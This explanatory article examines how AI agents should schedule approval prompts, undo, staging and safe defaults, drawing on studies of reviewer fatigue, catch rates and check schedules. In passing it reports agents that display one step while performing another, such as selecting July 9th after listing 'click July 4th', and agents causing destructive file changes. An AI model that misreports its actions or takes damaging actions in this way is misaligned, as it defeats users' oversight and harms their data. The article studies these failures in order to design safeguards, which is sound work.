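Suppose 2 percent of actions are mismatches. Dana takes 0.3 minutes to answer a prompt, and she wrongly stops 2 percent of good actions, which costs her 10 minutes each time. The false alarms add about 0.2 minutes per prompt, so *c* is 0.5 minutes. If a mismatch that gets through costs her 500 minutes, the value of a prompt depends on her catch rate:

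| Catch rate | Minutes saved per check | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 13.6% | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

The two lower rates come from Anthropic's test with planted commands and are only an illustration. Nobody has measured Dana's catch rate for files she forgot to mention.

The condition also shows how serious a mistake has to be to justify a prompt. If the reviewer catches every mismatch, the mistake has to take more than 25 minutes to repair. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent, it has to take more than 184 minutes, so a prompt about something Dana could repair in an hour wastes her time on average. If the agent improves and only 0.2 percent of its actions are mismatches, the threshold rises to about 31 hours at the same catch rate.

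In practice, *p* is hard to estimate. The benchmark rates in earlier sections come from tasks designed to provoke failures, and an agent that misreads an instruction may be confident in its reading.

### How extra prompts can reduce protection

The condition treats each prompt separately, but answering one prompt may leave the user less attentive to the next. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions, each with a 2 percent chance of not matching what the user intended. A mismatch would waste 5 minutes if it happened in one of the first 55 actions and 500 minutes if it happened in one of the last five.

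If the agent asks only about the last five, and Dana catches 17 percent of mismatches, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the prompts take 2.5 minutes and save 8.5. If the agent asks about all 60, her catch rate may have fallen to 5 percent by the time the serious ones appear. Those five prompts would then save only 2.5 minutes, and the other 55 at most 0.9. Asking about all 60 would therefore take 30 minutes and save less than half as much time as asking about five. This assumes that the earlier prompts caused the testers' drop in attention, which Anthropic's experiment doesn't establish.

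Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same effect with 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. In one version, the simulated reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When the system referred 64 percent of actions to this reviewer, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 percent when it referred every action. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the ranking of prompting policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, and that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered.

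*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, in real work, people who reviewed code written by agents approved more of it over time and commented 28 percent less. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This suggests they looked less carefully, though some may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

Someone who runs several agents has to divide their attention between them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the burden of a question into notifying the person, answering, and the delay to the task. An agent with other work can ask early and carry on while it waits. It can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it succeeds. The best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so the agents can't find the best order if each ranks only its own. In simulations, a method that estimated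 how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced the total burden by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three common rules. The simulated person always answered correctly and never got tired.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

When a task has many steps, it also matters where the checks come. To find out how people supervise such tasks, Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use agents for five tasks, including planning a trip, editing an image and playing a cooking game (*When Should Users Check?*, 2026).

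People usually looked at the final result first to *confirm* that it was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to *diagnose* where the agent first went wrong, told it how to *correct* that step, and waited while it *redid* the work from there. They reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 runs and the correction stage in 33. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end.

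The most common error was that the agent displayed one step and did another. In one run, the list of steps included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected July 9th. Someone who checked only the list would have approved the wrong date.

Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to calculate when an agent should pause for a check. Suppose the user knows that the first *i* steps are right, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from then until the whole task is right is:

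*T*(*i*, *j*) = time to confirm
+ P(steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right) × *V*(*j*)
+ Σ P(the first error is in step *m*) × [time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct step *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*, so it is the expected time with the best schedule. The last term is *V*(*m* − 1) because the agent's second attempt can also go wrong, so only the steps before *m* count as right. The formula leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt at each step, which is the same under any schedule.

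### A schedule for five steps

Because each value depends on later ones, the calculation starts at the end and works backwards. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent gets its five steps right with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time, which doesn't affect the schedule because the user has to correct every error eventually.

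If the first four steps are right, the only option is to check after step 5. There is a 15 percent chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case the user diagnoses it, the agent redoes it, and the user checks again:

*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4)), so *V*(4) = 1.3/0.85 = 1.53

If only the first three steps are right, the next check can come after step 4 or step 5. The expected time is 3.06 with a check after step 4 and 2.39 with a check after step 5, so the later check is better. The table continues the calculation back to the start, with the best choice in each row in bold.

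| Steps known to be right | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | – | – | **1.53** |
| 3 | – | – | – | 3.06 | **2.39** |
| 2 | – | – | 3.72 | 3.55 | **3.22** |
| 1 | – | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.90 | 6.14 |
| 0 | 7.77 | **7.51** | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 |

The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5, which takes 7.5 units on average. Checking after every step takes 9.0, and checking only at the end takes 9.7. The 9.49 in the table is slightly lower because it allows earlier checks once the user has found an error. The first two steps are the least reliable, so it makes sense to check them before the agent builds on them. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the user knows that step 1 was right, and the next check comes after step 3.

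A more reliable agent needs fewer checks. According to the calculation, a 16-step image-editing task should have a check after nearly every step if each step has at most a 70 percent chance of being right, but only one check, at the end, if that chance is 99 percent.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that made planted errors. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game, each with 8 to 16 steps. Each person supervised each kind of task once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end.

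The calculated checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 percent. They shortened it by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the calculated checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference.

The experiment probably overstates the average saving because every task in the comparison contained an error. Participants saw only one error-free run, which was not part of the comparison. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used to calculate the schedules, about a third of runs would have had no error, and extra checks in those runs only add time.

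The time also includes waiting for the agent, which made up 78 percent of the total. In the calculation, a minute of waiting counts the same as a minute of checking. But if Dana does something else while the agent runs, an interruption may bother her more than a few extra minutes of redoing work.

The experiment compared calculated schedules only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people need a calculated schedule. A check halfway through might have worked nearly as well. In separate simulations, the calculated schedules were only slightly faster than the best of several schedules that placed checks at random.

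### When a check doesn't settle whether the work is right

The calculation assumes that each step is either right or wrong, that users always recognise an error at a check, and that the agent can redo anything. The eight-person study shows problems with the first two assumptions. In two hotel-booking runs, people couldn't say whether the agent had made a mistake. It had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would prefer. In three runs of the cooking game, people saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the first error.

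A check where the user misses an error can do more harm than no check. Suppose Dana approves the first two steps of a task although step 2 is wrong. Both steps now count as right in the calculation. When she later notices that the result is wrong, she starts her search at step 3 and may spend a long time in the wrong part of the work. An extra check is therefore worth less than its calculated value if people often miss errors, as they did in the plan and approval experiments.

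The third assumption fails for irreversible actions. Zhou and colleagues place checks after steps, but if the agent permanently deletes Dana's files, a check afterward can't bring them back. The agent has to ask before the deletion, when Dana can see only a description or a dry run. Zhou and colleagues suggest always checking high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

For such actions, a check can be worth having and still offer little protection. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing damage worth 50,000 minutes, or about 100 working days. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of these disasters saves an average of 6.8 minutes per prompt, far more than the prompt takes, but still misses 86 percent of them. If Dana's business couldn't survive one, she needs a stronger safeguard than a prompt, such as denying the agent permission to delete.

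Irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A model classified the calls from limited context, so the true share could differ. At 0.8 percent, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions. Rare actions can still cause much of the harm. In the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, where they could tell whether the damage was lasting, it was permanent in 40 percent of cases and took the user substantial effort to repair in another 29 percent.

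### Undo instead of asking

If an action is reversible, the agent can go ahead and let the user undo it. *GoEX* (2024) proposed this approach, in which people judge the outcome instead of approving each action beforehand. For example, its software could save a copy of an email before deleting it.

Unlike a prompt, undo takes Dana's time only when something goes wrong. Suppose again that 2 percent of actions are mismatches and each one wastes 500 minutes if nobody fixes it. Dana notices half of them in time to undo them, which takes 10 minutes each.

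| Approach | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| No check and no undo | 10 minutes |
| Asking, with a catch rate of 13.6% | 9.1 minutes |
| Undo, with half the mistakes noticed in time | 5.1 minutes |
| Asking, with a perfect reviewer | 0.5 minutes |

Undo is better than the prompt with the 13.6 percent catch rate if Dana notices at least 9 percent of the mistakes in time. She may well notice that many, because a missing file is easier to notice than a doubtful command. Among the misuse reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, 83 percent of users noticed it immediately, though people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

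Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this way of working. Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

### What undo requires

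*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. Moving Dana's files to the archive meets these conditions if she can move them back. Deleting them fails the second condition if only the IT department can restore the backup. Emailing a client fails the third, whatever backups exist.

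Undo can also destroy later work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased text that someone added after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved additions made in a separate paragraph but left overlapping edits unresolved. If a colleague updates an archived template before Dana reverses the move, the harness shouldn't simply bring back the old copy.

It is often unclear whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unclassified tool as irreversible unless a trusted source describes its effects. When Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft classifications with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched. Their rules also didn't reduce prompts. A version that also guards against data leaks would have produced 1,904 prompts across 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, nine more than a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

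*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before the user approves an action. Dana could then see "To undo this, move 412 files back from the archive" and judge whether that would be enough.

### Staging and safe defaults

Another way to avoid interruptions is to stage changes, as YoloFS does, and apply them only when the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agents mistook the destructive changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them because they were only staged. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed fewer interactions with the user.

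The same idea can work for some actions outside the computer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, a system that keeps such actions in an outbox until it has validated them. Dana's message to the team could wait there until she has looked at the folder. But restoring an earlier state after a message has been sent can make the agent send it again, unless the system records what it has already sent.

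Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered had a way to reverse past actions or changes. Even fewer had a way to undo effects in the outside world, such as payments.

A safe default is simpler, because the agent just chooses the option that does less harm if it has guessed wrong. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an appointment. In Dana's case, the safe default is archiving. Some tasks have no safe default, such as paying an invoice that is due tonight when two suppliers have the same name.

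Archiving also gives Dana more time to notice a mistake than undo does. If the harness keeps deleted files for 30 days and the accountant asks for them in spring, she can recover them only if they were archived.
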